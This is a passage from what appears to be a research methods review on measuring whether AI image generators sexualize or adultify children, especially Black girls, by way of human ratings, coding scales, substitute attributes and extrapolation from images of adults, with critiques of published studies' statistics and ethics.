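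Because the pictures are meant to be innocent, the team can usually keep them, and critics can show them to new raters or ask different questions about them. People are also better than classifiers at judging context, and know that a leotard is normal in a gymnastics hall. But this method measures something milder than sexualization, so researchers have to argue that the ratings are evidence of it. The team still has to screen the pictures, because a harmless prompt sometimes produces a sexual one, and even a picture of a clothed child can be unlawful.

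### Two meanings of adultification

Researchers have used this design to study adultification, in which people see Black girls as older than they are. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, by Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University, reviews evidence that adults tend to overestimate the ages of Black children and see them as less innocent. Researchers have linked this to more school suspensions and to unnecessary tests for sexually transmitted infections.

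Media researchers also use the word "adultification" to describe pictures. In *Sexualization, Youthification, and Adultification*, Gerding Speno and Stevens Aubrey (2018) apply it to images of girls "dressed up" to look like women. They examined 540 images from American magazines and found this more often than women dressed to look like girls.

Raters might guess 17 both for a grown woman and for a 12-year-old in adult clothes and makeup, and an image generator could produce either. A careful survey would therefore ask separately how old the person is and how old her clothes and makeup are meant to make her look.

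### Four generators and 192 raters

Castleman and Korolova tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Playground v2.5, FLUX.1-dev and Meta's image generator. From each generator, they requested pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18, with 60 pictures for each combination of race and age, for a total of 1,440.

In January 2025 the researchers recruited 192 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Half were women, a third were White, a third were Black, and the rest were Asian or of another race. Six people rated each picture. They estimated the girl's age and used five-point scales to rate how tight her outfit was, how much the neckline covered, how much the outfit covered overall, and how revealing it was. None of the questions were about pose, gaze or framing. The researchers had also tried using CLIP scores and a language model to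 rate the pictures, but neither described them faithfully.

The table gives the average for Black girls minus the average for White girls. An asterisk marks p below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Age in prompt | Measure | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Perceived age (years) | 0.41 | 0.23 | −1.24* | −0.40 |
| 10 | Revealing clothes (points) | 0.27* | 0.51* | 0.04 | 0.17 |
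| 14 | Perceived age (years) | 1.16* | 0.84 | −0.52 | −2.69 |
| 14 | Revealing clothes (points) | 0.20 | 0.71* | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| 18 | Perceived age (years) | 2.21* | 3.47* | 2.47* | −0.54 |
| 18 | Revealing clothes (points) | 0.21 | 0.77* | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Castleman and Korolova conclude that Meta's generator and Playground adultify Black girls, and that Stable Diffusion and FLUX show no similar bias. The clothing results support the conclusion about Playground, where the gap is significant at every age. Meta's clothing gap is small, and significant only at age 10. The largest age gaps come from prompts for 18-year-olds, who are adults. At 10 and 14, Black girls were rated significantly older in only one of eight comparisons (Meta's at 14), and significantly younger in one. Stable Diffusion's age gap reverses, from 1.2 years younger at 10 to 2.5 years older at 18, so its bias is more accurately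 called inconsistent than absent.

For prompts at 14 and 18, raters scored the outfits from Stable Diffusion and FLUX as significantly more revealing than those from the other two generators. In a blog post about the study, *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) suggest that a smaller gap between groups may come with more sexualization of both. Four generators are too few to establish that, but a buyer who compared them only on racial bias would have preferred the two that produced more revealing outfits. Wolfe and colleagues compared girls with boys, so the high rate they reported for an early Stable Diffusion doesn't conflict with the small racial gap in clothing here.

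The same paper reports that several language models gave harsher punishments to Black girls than to White girls and attributed more romantic and sexual experience to the Black girls.

### Prompts, statistics and safeguards

Every prompt specified the same garment and included one of three adjectives about the girl's looks, one of them sexual. The published gaps are averaged across all three adjectives, so they don't show whether the bias would appear without the sexual one. Specifying the garment makes the clothes easier to compare but hides any tendency of the generators to choose different kinds of garment for different girls.

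The researchers don't say whether their t-tests counted each rating or each picture as one observation, and this affects which differences are significant. Six people's ratings of one picture are not six independent pieces of evidence about the generator. The reported agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71 to 0.72 for each generator. If agreement is similar within a single race and age, treating every rating as independent would make the standard errors about half as large as they should be. Playground's clothing gaps might remain significant after a correction of that size, but Meta's probably would not. If the researchers first averaged the six ratings of each picture, no correction is necessary.

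Raters may also share a prejudice. If Americans tend to see Black girls as older than they are, raters will do the same with generated pictures, and their bias will be mistaken for the generator's. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge this risk and used descriptive scales to reduce it. They treat the high agreement among raters as a sign that they largely succeeded, but a shared prejudice could also produce high agreement.

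Prejudice among the raters could explain the size of any one gap more easily than the differences between generators. A prejudice that added a year to every Black girl's apparent age would raise the gap for all four generators by a year, so it couldn't explain why the gap at age 10 was positive for Meta and negative for Stable Diffusion. It could explain most of Meta's gap at 14, which would fall from 1.16 years to 0.16 without it. Researchers could estimate the prejudice by having the same people guess the ages of real Black and White girls from ordinary photographs, used with their families' consent, and then subtract the average error for each group from the ratings. They could also report the gaps separately for Black and White raters.

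The study included no pictures of Asian or Latina girls because of the cost of raters. Its image results therefore don't show whether a bias is specific to Black girls or reflects a difference between White girls and girls of all other races.

The preprint gives the raters' pay, about $12 to $15 an hour, but doesn't mention an ethics review or any screening of the pictures before raters saw them. This is a serious omission because the study put a sexual adjective in prompts about children. Neutral prompts would reduce the danger but not remove it. A safer procedure would check every picture with a classifier first, warn raters what they might see, and let them stop without losing pay. It would also need a plan, agreed with a lawyer beforehand, for handling any picture that might be illegal.

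### Scales from media research

Researchers who study magazines and shops have rated clothed people for decades, and some of their scales cover more than clothing. In *Equal Opportunity Objectification?*, Hatton and Trautner (2011) scored 1,006 images of men and women from *Rolling Stone* covers on 11 items, for a maximum of 23 points. Clothing or nudity counts for up to 5 points and touch for up to 3. Pose, mouth, accompanying text, and emphasis on each of three body areas count for up to 2 points each. A body shot instead of a head shot, a sex act, and sexual role play count for 1 point each. A total of 0 to 4 means "nonsexualized", 5 to 9 "sexualized", and 10 or more "hypersexualized".

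Two of the covers show why clothing alone is a poor measure. One showed the members of a rock band and the other showed the model Laetitia Casta, all naked and kneeling. The band scored 9 because they slumped and looked somberly at the camera with their mouths closed. Casta scored 15, largely because of her pose and expression.

In *"Putting on" Sexiness*, Goodin, Van Denburg and colleagues (2011) developed a scheme for coding children's clothes and applied it to 5,666 items of girls' clothing on the websites of 15 American stores. Coders counted an item as sexualizing if it revealed or emphasized the chest, waist, buttocks or legs, had features associated with sexiness such as leopard print, or carried suggestive writing. They also noted childlike features, such as pastel butterflies or frills. They classed 69% of the items as only childlike, 4% as only sexualizing, and 25% as both, which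 they called "ambiguously sexualizing".

In a check of the scheme, 38 college students rated the sexiness of a childlike, an ambiguous and a sexualizing version of a shirt, a dress and a swimsuit. For all three garments, they rated the childlike version lowest, and their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. This suggests that childlike details such as frills and bows don't cancel the effect of a sexualizing cut, but with only one garment of each kind, the result may depend on the examples. *Low-Cut Shirts and High-Heeled Shoes*, a study of girls in two teen magazines, counts sexualizing and childlike features separately, which avoids the assumption that one cancels the other.

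Childlike clothing can have opposite meanings on different scales. Hatton and Trautner's *Rolling Stone* scale counts it as a sign of sexual role play, because the people on magazine covers are nearly always adults. On a child, it is usually just ordinary clothing. Researchers who use the scale to rate generated images of children have to remove or reverse that item.

### Scoring one picture

Suppose a generator draws a full-length picture of a girl of about ten sitting on a park bench. She wears a sleeveless, knee-length cotton dress and smiles broadly, with her hands folded on a library book. A coder using the *Rolling Stone* scale without the role-play item would score the picture as follows.

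| Item | What the coder sees | Original score | Score adapted for a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Bare arms and shoulders | 1 | 0, normal for summer |
| Touch | Folded hands | 1 | 0 |
| Pose | Sitting | 1 | 0, unless the pose imitates an adult model's |
| Framing | Whole body visible | 1 | 0, unless the crop draws attention to part of the body |
| Mouth | Broad smile | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining items | Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 |
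| Total | | 4 | 0 |

The original total, 4, is the highest that still counts as nonsexualized. If the girl stopped smiling to read and her lips parted slightly, the extra point for her mouth would bring the total to 5 and the picture would count as sexualized, even though nothing sexual has happened. The points for sitting and folded hands make sense on a scale for cover models, where such details add up with stronger signals, but they are noise in pictures of children at play or at school.

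The five-point scales from the generator study would work better here, and raters would probably choose 1 or 2 for each question. Under Goodin and colleagues' scheme, the dress would be childlike, but a coder who thought a sash emphasized the waist would have to call it ambiguously sexualizing.

The adapted scores in the table are only an illustration, and a real scale would need testing on ordinary photographs before being used on a generator. If school portraits or family snapshots often scored high, the scale would be measuring something other than sexualization. Researchers should also report the scores for each item separately, because a difference in total score between Black and White girls could come entirely from one group being shown seated more often.

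Trained coders usually agree more than strangers do. Hatton and Trautner, who had written the rules together, agreed almost perfectly on the three categories in a sample of covers, with a kappa of 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). Such high agreement shows that coders can apply a rule, but not that other people would agree that what the rule describes is sexual.

### What revealing clothes measure

How revealing a garment is depends heavily on its type. Goodin and colleagues found sexualizing features in 67% of swimsuits and 56% of dresses, but only 18% of tops. If a generator put Black girls at the beach and White girls in classrooms, the difference in their clothing would reflect a bias in setting. Researchers could separate this from a bias in clothing by naming the setting in the prompt, with half the pictures in a library and half at a pool.

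Raters' standards also vary. A PBS article by de Melker (2013) quotes a source as saying that what people consider appropriate to wear on the street differs between countries. Goodin and colleagues note that some people have interpreted the hijab as a sign of sexual objectification and others as freedom from it. All the raters in the generator study lived in the United States, so their scores may be a fair guide to how Americans see the pictures, but raters elsewhere could find a different gap or none.

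Clothing ratings can also miss sexualization, as with the "Flirt" T-shirt or a fully dressed child in a seductive pose. A survey should therefore ask directly whether the picture sexualizes the child, even if the answers are less consistent than those about necklines.

Ratings of perceived age and revealing clothing may not be independent. Live Science's *Sexualized Clothing on Kids Sends Troubling Signals* describes research in which people judged preteen girls in sexualized clothes to be less competent and less moral than girls in age-appropriate ones. Clothes may also affect guesses about age, in which case a difference in clothing would by itself produce a difference in perceived age. Researchers could test this by showing some raters only the faces and others only the clothes, with the person digitally removed. Showing only the clothes would also prevent raters' views of Black girls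 from influencing the clothing scores.

### Pictures that never reach the raters

Raters see only the images that the generator agrees to make and the researcher doesn't screen out. Refusals and screening are meant to remove the worst images, so the rate of sexualization among the rest will usually be too low. If they remove a larger share of images from one of the two groups, the comparison between the groups will also be wrong.

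A hypothetical generator makes 100 pictures each of groups A and B. In the first case, it treats the groups identically, but the filter catches more of the sexualized pictures of A. In the second case, it sexualizes B twice as often, and the filter catches most of the sexualized pictures of B.

| Case | Group | Sexualized before removal | Removed | Left for raters | Sexualized among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
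| Equal treatment | A | 10 | 9 | 91 | 1 (1%) |
| Equal treatment | B | 10 | 4 | 96 | 6 (6%) |
| B sexualized more | A | 10 | 5 | 95 | 5 (5%) |
| B sexualized more | B | 20 | 16 | 84 | 4 (5%) |

Raters would find a sixfold bias in the first case, where there is none, and would miss almost all of the large bias in the second. The filter also changes average clothing scores. If each sexualized picture would score 5 for revealing clothes and the others average 1.4, both groups in the first case average 1.76 before filtering. Afterward, A averages 1.44 and B averages 1.63. The filter alone creates this gap of almost 0.2, which is about the size of the gaps that Castleman and Korolova found for Meta's generator.

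Meta's generator was also the only one of the four that refused requests. It refused only prompts with the sexual adjective, and in a separate test it refused less often for Black girls than for White or Asian girls. The differences were not statistically significant, but the test was small, with as few as 15 requests per prompt. With 15 requests for each race, even a generator that refused every request for White girls would have to accept a third of those for Black girls for the difference to be significant. Unequal refusals could therefore explain part of Meta's clothing gap.

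How likely this explanation is depends on how the refusals work. A system that checks finished pictures lets the milder ones through, while one that reads only the prompt refuses before there are any pictures to select from. Meta's generator sometimes granted and sometimes refused the same request, which could mean that it was checking pictures or that its response to the prompt varied. The study still reports a full 360 pictures from Meta, so the researchers may have repeated refused requests until they had enough. If so, the equal group sizes don't show how many attempts each group took.

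Refusals can also affect which generators researchers study. Castleman and Korolova left out Google's Imagen because it refused so many prompts about minors. Researchers' own screening can distort results too. The classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited flagged lighter-skinned people more often, so screening with one could remove more innocent pictures of White girls, or catch more of the sexualized ones.

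Researchers can reduce this problem by recording every attempt and reporting a range. The low end counts all removed pictures as innocent, and the high end counts them all as sexualized. In the equal-treatment case, the range is 1% to 10% for A and 6% to 10% for B. These ranges overlap, so a careful researcher would not claim a bias. The range is useful only when removals are rare. If a generator refuses half of all requests, the range is 50 percentage points wide.

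### From mild bias to severe bias

Suppose raters, screening and settings were all perfect, and Black girls still wore slightly more revealing clothes. In a simple model, though not necessarily in practice, the generator would then also make more sexualized pictures of them. If the scores for White girls form a bell curve and a picture counts as sexualized when it is at least two standard deviations above their average, 2.3% of their pictures qualify. Moving the curve up by 0.3 standard deviations for Black girls nearly doubles the rate, to 4.5%.

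But the conclusion depends on scores varying equally in both groups. If the scores for Black girls had the same higher average but varied only 80% as much, 1.7% would be over the threshold, a lower share than for White girls. Screening removes the pictures that would show which model is right. Severe pictures could also have a different cause, such as pornography in the training data, which might have little effect on the generator's pictures of an ordinary school day.

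A clothing gap between groups in non-sexual pictures tells researchers only about those pictures, but it is a reason for someone with legal authority to examine the rest. Researchers can look at both sexual and non-sexual pictures of adults, so they could test whether the adult groups shown in slightly more revealing clothes are also the ones the generator sexualizes most. A strong link across many generators would make a small clothing gap a more useful warning, though researchers would still have to assume that the link holds for children.

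## Drawings and substitute concepts as stand-ins

A researcher could use a stand-in for sexualized pictures instead of rating ordinary ones. They could change the style by asking for cartoons, paintings or dolls and counting how many are sexualized. Or they could keep the child realistic and replace the sexual element with something harmless, such as glasses. Drawings are informative only if the generator treats drawn girls as it treats photographed ones, and glasses are informative only if it handles them as it would handle sexual content.

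### Whether drawings predict photographs

No published study seems to have compared how often a generator sexualizes people in drawings and in photographs, so it is unclear whether results from drawings apply to photographs. Using drawings also has only a limited legal advantage, since an obscene cartoon of a child can be a crime too.

A generator learns different styles largely from different pictures. Photographs of girls on the web come from sources such as family albums, shops and news sites, while drawings of girls come from picture books, comics and fan art. Some of those drawings are deliberately sexual. *The assessment of the biological age of children's characters* (Bisiecka and Borysławski, 2022) describes lolicon and shotacon, genres of Japanese comics and animation that show minors in sexual contexts and are easy to find outside Japan. A generator that had learned from such material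 might sexualize girls only in that style, while one whose drawings came mostly from picture books might do so only in photographs. Because a result for watercolors may not hold for anime, "drawing" is too broad a category for a single test.

Words that name a style can also bring in sexual content. On the deliberately sexual requests in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, the two older versions of Stable Diffusion could not separate art-related words from nude female figures. Adding a request for a painting to an otherwise neutral prompt may therefore add sexual content as well as change the style. If a generator sexualized drawn girls more often than photographed ones, the cause could be what it had learned about art, and results from drawings would overstate the problem in photographs.

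The closest study to a comparison by style is *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025). It found relatively little bias in general-purpose models and in models tuned for photographic realism. Models that kept producing particular characters or art styles often strayed from the user's prompt. But the study measured general bias, such as how evenly different objects appeared, and did not compare rates of sexualization. The models it compared also differed in training as well as style.

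To test whether results from drawings carry over to photographs, a researcher would have to give each generator the same neutral prompts about adult women and men, changing only the style, from photographs to several kinds of drawing. Drawings would provide some evidence about photographs if the gap in sexualization between women and men were similar in every style, and if generators with a large gap in photographs also had a large gap in drawings. Existing work on adults doesn't make this comparison. Abdel Magid and colleagues, for example, asked only for photographs.

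### Age and race in drawn faces

Even if a generator behaved the same way in every style, people might see its drawings differently. Artists simplify faces and often enlarge the eyes, which removes some of the cues viewers use to judge age.

Bisiecka and Borysławski tested how well anime faces indicate a character's age. They collected front-facing pictures of 173 characters aged 10 to 18, whose ages were given in the story or in published notes, and measured the eyes and the distances from the pupils to the nose, mouth and chin. Older characters had smaller eyes relative to the face and a longer lower face. Equations based on these measurements came within two years of the assigned age for 67% of male characters but only 35% of female ones.

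The figure for female characters is worse than it looks. If their ages were spread evenly from 10 to 18, a person who guessed 14 every time would be within two years for five of the nine ages, or 56%. The equations probably did worse than that because they divide each measurement by a small slope, which turns slight differences between drawings into large differences in estimated age. Human viewers also use hair, clothes and the plot, so they may do better. Still, a researcher can't assume that raters can tell a drawn girl of 12 from a drawn girl of 16, and if they can't, a curve of sexualization by age means little.

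Style could also shift the apparent age of every character in the same direction. In *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age*, people generally judged faces to be younger when features such as the eyebrows stood out more from the skin. Many drawings have dark outlines around the eyes and brows, so the same effect might make drawn people look younger, though the study did not test drawings. Creţu and colleagues provide some evidence from generated pictures of children. With one of their two training collections, raters judged the dolls to be 1.25 years younger than the photographed children, after adjusting for other differences. With the other, the gap was 0.4 years and could have been due to chance. Artistic pictures did not differ significantly from photographs with either collection. The dolls and the photographs showed different children, so any gap could come from a change in how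 people judge age or in whom the generator depicts. Redrawing photographs of people of known age, with their consent, would separate these explanations.

Race may be even harder to compare in drawings. Lu (2009), in *What Race Do They Represent*, showed 341 anime characters to 1,046 raters, most of them White. The creators intended more than half of the characters to be Asian and only a small fraction to be White, yet raters saw many as White. A study comparing drawn Black and White girls would need to check that raters saw the race named in the prompt, or it might count some pictures in the wrong group.

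### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues kept children in their experiment and used a stand-in for sexual content. They were testing a recommendation from Thorn and other child-safety organizations that developers remove pictures of children from any training data that contains adult sexual content. A generator that has learned about children from some pictures and about sex from others may be able to combine them, so removing known CSAM is not enough. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this kind of advice, but Creţu and colleagues found no earlier study of whether it works.

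A direct test would have meant generating CSAM, so the researchers substituted "wearing glasses" for "sexually explicit conduct" and treated a picture of a child wearing glasses as the unwanted output. They chose glasses because glasses raise no ethical concern and, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether a viewer sees that person as a child.

The researchers then trained generators from scratch on about 2.3 million captioned pictures from CC3M and 34.3 million from LAION-Face. For each collection, they trained one generator on all the pictures and another on those left after an automated, imperfect filter had removed most pictures of children. They kept the training method and the order of the pictures the same so that differences in the output would come from the filtering. This is a major advantage over comparing commercial generators, which differ in many ways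 at once.

The researchers requested 2,400 pictures of children wearing glasses and recruited 1,135 adults through Prolific to rate them. Each person saw only 12 pictures, all from the same experiment, so that nobody would judge one generator's output by comparing it with another's. At least three people rated each picture, and the average was five. Raters used a seven-point scale to record how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. They also recorded how old the youngest person looked and whether the picture looked like a photograph of a person, a doll or a work of art. A university ethics board approved the study.

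Filtering made images of a child wearing glasses harder to generate but did not prevent them, and it offered no protection for models that anyone can download and modify.

Filtering also raised the children's average apparent age from about 7.5 years (7.6 for CC3M and 7.4 for LAION-Face) to about 15 (15.0 and 15.4). These averages include only pictures that raters thought showed a child wearing glasses. They leave out obvious adults, so the shift across all the generators' output was probably larger.

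Such a shift would complicate any study of sexualization. Suppose a developer filters its training data, and its generator then produces teenagers when asked for eight-year-olds. If the share of sexualized pictures also changes, the cause could be the filtering itself or the change in age. A researcher would have to compare pictures in which the children look the same age, as well as pictures requested for the same age.

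Filtering also changed pictures of adults. When the researchers asked for a mother, the filtered generators produced women who looked about 9 to 12 years older. In the LAION-Face version, the odds that a mother looked like a doll or a work of art rather than a photographed person were 3.7 times as high after filtering. A developer's attempt to protect children can therefore change the style of pictures even when nobody has asked for a drawing, which is another reason to record style whenever models are compared.

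### The limits of glasses as a substitute

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their proxy. All the pictures in the study contain faces, while offenders may prefer pictures without faces because these make a child harder to identify. Any visible bodies are clothed, and the study did not test poses. The researchers also expect CSAM to be more complex than a child wearing glasses, so a generator might be able to produce the latter but not the former. They can't lawfully check this.

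Glasses may also be too common a feature for this test. Many ordinary photographs show children wearing them, so the unfiltered generators were probably trained on such pictures. The filter left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, and some of those children presumably wore glasses. A generator could therefore succeed by reproducing a kind of picture from its training data, without combining two concepts it had learned separately. Kale and colleagues' experiment with blond hair and eyeglasses addressed this problem more directly.

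Results for glasses also don't carry over to a product with safety filters, because a filter that blocks sexual content isn't designed to block glasses. This didn't affect a study of training data, but it would be a problem in an audit of a commercial generator.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes detecting harmful LoRAs, small add-on files that change what an image generator produces, by examining the files themselves. Its researchers also used only harmless substitutes to train and test their detector, and they warn that good results on these don't guarantee that it would recognize LoRAs made for CSAM.

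*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) offers a partial solution. It presents a method for assessing, without making any pictures, whether someone has specialized a generator in CSAM. The researchers tested the method on harmless tasks as well as on the real problem, but they never held CSAM or the specialized models, which stayed with authorized organizations. A similar division of labor could test a proxy for sexualization bias. Academics would measure the proxy, and an authorized partner would measure actual sexualization in the same generators and share only the counts. However, the partner would need permission to generate pictures as well as to hold them.

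### Requested and unrequested additions

A perfect substitute for CSAM would still not make the glasses experiment a test of sexualization bias, because its prompts asked for glasses. The experiment estimated

P(child with glasses | the prompt asks for a child and glasses)

whereas a study of bias needs something like

P(child with glasses | the prompt asks only for a child)

and has to compare it between girls and boys. The experiment with glasses made no such comparison.

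Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. This measure also reflects the study's purpose, since it suits a determined offender, who can discard the failures. Someone making an innocent request would be more concerned with how often a single attempt produces a sexualized image of a child.

Wu and colleagues found that, in their sets of matched prompts, objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for women and men, but objects the prompt did not mention appeared at different rates. In one set, changing the person's gender changed the musical instrument. A researcher who checked only the requested objects would have found little bias and missed the differences in the rest of the picture.

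Convincing evidence that a generator can't combine two concepts would still be reassuring, because it then couldn't combine them by default either. Evidence that it can combine them would leave the default rate unknown. The glasses experiment could at most provide evidence that it can, and only if glasses behave like sexual content.

### Designing a proxy for bias

A proxy for sexualization bias should be something the generator adds when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) offers a useful model. It examined attributes of people in pictures using two kinds of prompt. "Neutral" prompts gave only a person's gender and a context, while "explicit" prompts also named an attribute. The researchers measured how the frequency of each attribute differed between genders and combined the sizes of those differences into a single score.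 For a study of girls, the separate differences would be more useful, because the combined score doesn't show their direction.

Handbags are one possible attribute. The survey by Wan and colleagues describes earlier work that measured gender bias by checking whether a generator gave handbags to women and ties to men. The hypothetical results below show why a researcher should measure both conditions.

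| Person in the prompt | Handbag when requested | Handbag when not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 96% | 30% |
| Man | 94% | 4% |
| Girl aged eight | 95% | 12% |
| Boy aged eight | 93% | 1% |

When the prompt doesn't mention a handbag, girls are 12 times as likely as boys to have one, a gap of 11 percentage points that falls to two when the prompt asks for one. Prompts that ask for a handbag are still useful for checking what the generator can draw. If it could draw handbags for women but not for children, a low rate of unrequested handbags for girls would reflect that inability, not an absence of bias.

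The attribute should also be one that the generator is likely to have learned mainly from pictures of adults. A generator may sexualize girls because of associations it learned from pictures of women, and a good proxy would be learned the same way. Handbags, high heels and lipstick are better candidates than hair ribbons, which generators could learn from photographs of girls. Some eight-year-olds do carry handbags, so the researcher would need to know how often handbags appear in ordinary photographs of girls before treating 12% as an exaggeration. High heels and lipstick are more closely related to sexualization, but they are also harder to call harmless on a child, so they need more careful screening.

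One object is probably not enough. A generator might give girls handbags because it associates girls with shopping, which has little to do with sex. With a dozen attributes, the researcher could see whether the generator gives girls the features of adult women in general or only one or two of them. The settings should also be the same for every group. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this by combining each race and gender with the same 34 everyday objects and places, from a sandwich to a beach.

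The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that the proxy tracks sexualization. As with clothing ratings, researchers could test this on images of adults, by checking whether generators that add more of these attributes to women also sexualize women more. If they don't, the proxy measures only a stereotype about accessories.

This kind of proxy also lacks much of the legal protection that substitutes seem to offer. To count unrequested handbags, a researcher has to send the generator neutral prompts about girls. The legal risk is the same because the researcher would use the same prompts to measure sexualization directly.

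## Inferring from what the generator does with adults

Counting unrequested handbags still requires asking a generator for pictures of girls. A more cautious researcher could ask only for pictures of adults and use the results to estimate how the generator depicts children. Sexual pictures of adults are usually lawful to make and view, so the researcher can generate large samples and have people judge them.

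A researcher can measure sexualization at several adult ages, fit a trend and extend it below 18, or ignore age and assume that the gap between women and men also holds for girls and boys. Both methods assume that the pattern doesn't change at 18, and pictures of adults can't show whether it does.

### Extending a trend below 18

A straight line fitted to percentages can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians usually avoid this by fitting the line to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a picture is sexualized. A simple model is

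log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁(a − 18) + b₂f

where a is the age named in the prompt and f is 1 for women and 0 for men. The constant b₀ sets the level for men of 18, b₁ is the change with each year of age, and b₂ is the gap between the sexes, which this model keeps the same at every age.

Suppose judges call 40% of a generator's pictures of 20-year-old women sexualized, and 30% of its pictures of 30-year-old women. The log-odds are −0.41 and −0.85, a fall of 0.044 per year of age. Extending this line to age 14 gives predicted log-odds of −0.14, or a rate of 46%. With 500 pictures at each adult age, the 95% confidence interval for that prediction runs from 39% to 54%, nearly twice as wide as the interval at age 20.

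That interval assumes a straight line, but the line's predictions soon become hard to believe, reaching 56% for five-year-olds. If a generator sexualizes younger women more than older ones, a straight line must keep rising as age decreases, all the way through childhood. A curve could peak and then fall, but adult pictures may show only one side of the peak and so give little idea of where it is.

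Researchers can at least test the line within adulthood, by fitting it to ages 30 to 60 and checking whether it predicts the rate at 20. If it fails there, they have no reason to extend it to 14. If it succeeds, the test still says nothing about changes that affect only minors. To allow for such changes, the model needs two more terms:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁(a − 18) + b₂f + c₁m + c₂mf

Here m is 1 for anyone under 18 and 0 for adults, so the log-odds jump at 18 by c₁ for males and by c₁ + c₂ for females. In a study of adults, m is always 0 and both new terms vanish, so any values of c₁ and c₂ fit the data equally well, however many pictures the study includes. Assuming continuity at 18 means setting c₁ and c₂ to zero. Extending the line below 18 also means assuming that its slope stays the same.

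The second form of the inference assumes only that c₂ is zero. The rates for girls and boys may jump, provided their log-odds jump by the same amount. This assumption is weaker, but it lets only the odds ratio carry over from adults to children, not the difference in percentage points. If the rates are 40% for women and 8% for men, the odds for women are 7.7 times those for men. If a safeguard cuts the rate for girls to 1% and the odds ratio stays at 7.7, the rate for boys is 0.13%. The gap then shrinks from 32 percentage points to less than one, even though the assumption holds exactly.

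### What studies of adults have measured

Estimating the slope b₁ requires pictures of adults of several stated ages. Three audits of adult pictures are relevant, but none gave ages in years, so they can inform only the estimate of the gap between women and men.

The earliest study is Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 50 front-facing portraits for each of 136 prompts, most of which combined a gender with a continent or country. They decided to study sexualization only after the generator's filter began replacing pictures of women with black images. They scored the pictures with the same classifier library that Wolfe and colleagues had used. The average "sexy" score was 0.26 for women, 0.10 for non-binary people and 0.04 for men.

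Scores for women varied widely by country.

| Women from | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

These are average scores, so the figure for Venezuela doesn't mean that 77% of the pictures were sexualized. The paper describes the scores as probabilities that a picture belongs to each of five categories. If the categories exclude one another, two of the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the totals in the last column are above 1 for every country. The paper also gives the United Kingdom's score as 0.11 in one passage and 0.16 elsewhere.

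The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures. The pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasized the breasts and hips. The filter also blanked 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which probably lowered those countries' scores.

If the ranking is right, groups of women differ from one another more than women as a whole differ from men, so researchers would need a separate age trend for each group instead of one average for all women. They also could not assume that differences among women hold among girls. In Castleman and Korolova's ratings, one generator made Black girls look younger than White girls at 10 but older at 18.

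Leaving age out of the prompt doesn't hold it constant, either. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* used face-analysis software to estimate the ages of people in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The people looked younger in the newer version, and they tended to look younger when the prompt included a flattering word. If sexualization varies with age, two versions could have different rates of sexualization for the prompt "a woman" simply because they draw women of different ages. In both versions, though, the detector flagged women more often than men.

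*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* used human raters and did not find this gap. The researchers made 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a generator from the company Freepik. Sixty women and non-binary people in the United Kingdom, aged 20 to 35, rated 1,200 of the pictures for nudity or sexualization on a six-point scale, with three people rating each picture. For neutral prompts, the average ratings for pictures of women and men differed by 0.045 points (p = 1.000).

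A high p-value doesn't prove that two groups are equal. The study's analysis of variance implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 points, so the result is compatible with a true difference of up to a quarter of a point in either direction. The margin should be somewhat wider, because that calculation treats three ratings of one picture as independent. Even so, the study would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one between women and men in the 2022 experiment.

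Several things could explain the disagreement with the other two audits. NSFW classifiers tend to flag women too readily, and human raters may not share that bias. The generators and prompts also differed. The beauty study asked for full-length photographs and described people with adjectives that a language model had sorted into positive, negative and neutral. The neutral list included "curvy" and "full-figured", so some of the study's prompts were less neutral than one that names only a person's age, sex or race.

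Some of the study's other findings are less certain. It reports that 22% of the pictures contained explicit content, but this is the share of ratings in the upper half of the scale, and a rating of 4 out of 6 could mean mildly suggestive. It also concludes that women in neutral prompts received unusually low sexual ratings, but its tables don't state which group's average was subtracted from the other's. Readers therefore can't confirm which group was rated higher where the differences are larger. This doesn't affect the finding that women and men differed by almost nothing.

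The same raters estimated each person's age in bands such as 18 to 25 and 25 to 34, so this study is the closest of the three to what the extrapolation needs. Ratings for individual pictures would let someone check whether sexual content changes smoothly from one adult band to the next, but the paper reports only averages for groups of prompts. It notes that negatively worded prompts for non-binary people produced pictures that looked both younger and more sexual. Because these are group averages, the younger-looking people may not be the ones who were sexualized.

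Raters chose the under-18 band in 2.4% of their answers, although the prompts described adults. With three ratings for each of 1,200 pictures, that is about 86 answers, from between 29 and 86 pictures. Asking only for adults therefore does not keep apparent minors out of the sample.

### The one comparison across the line

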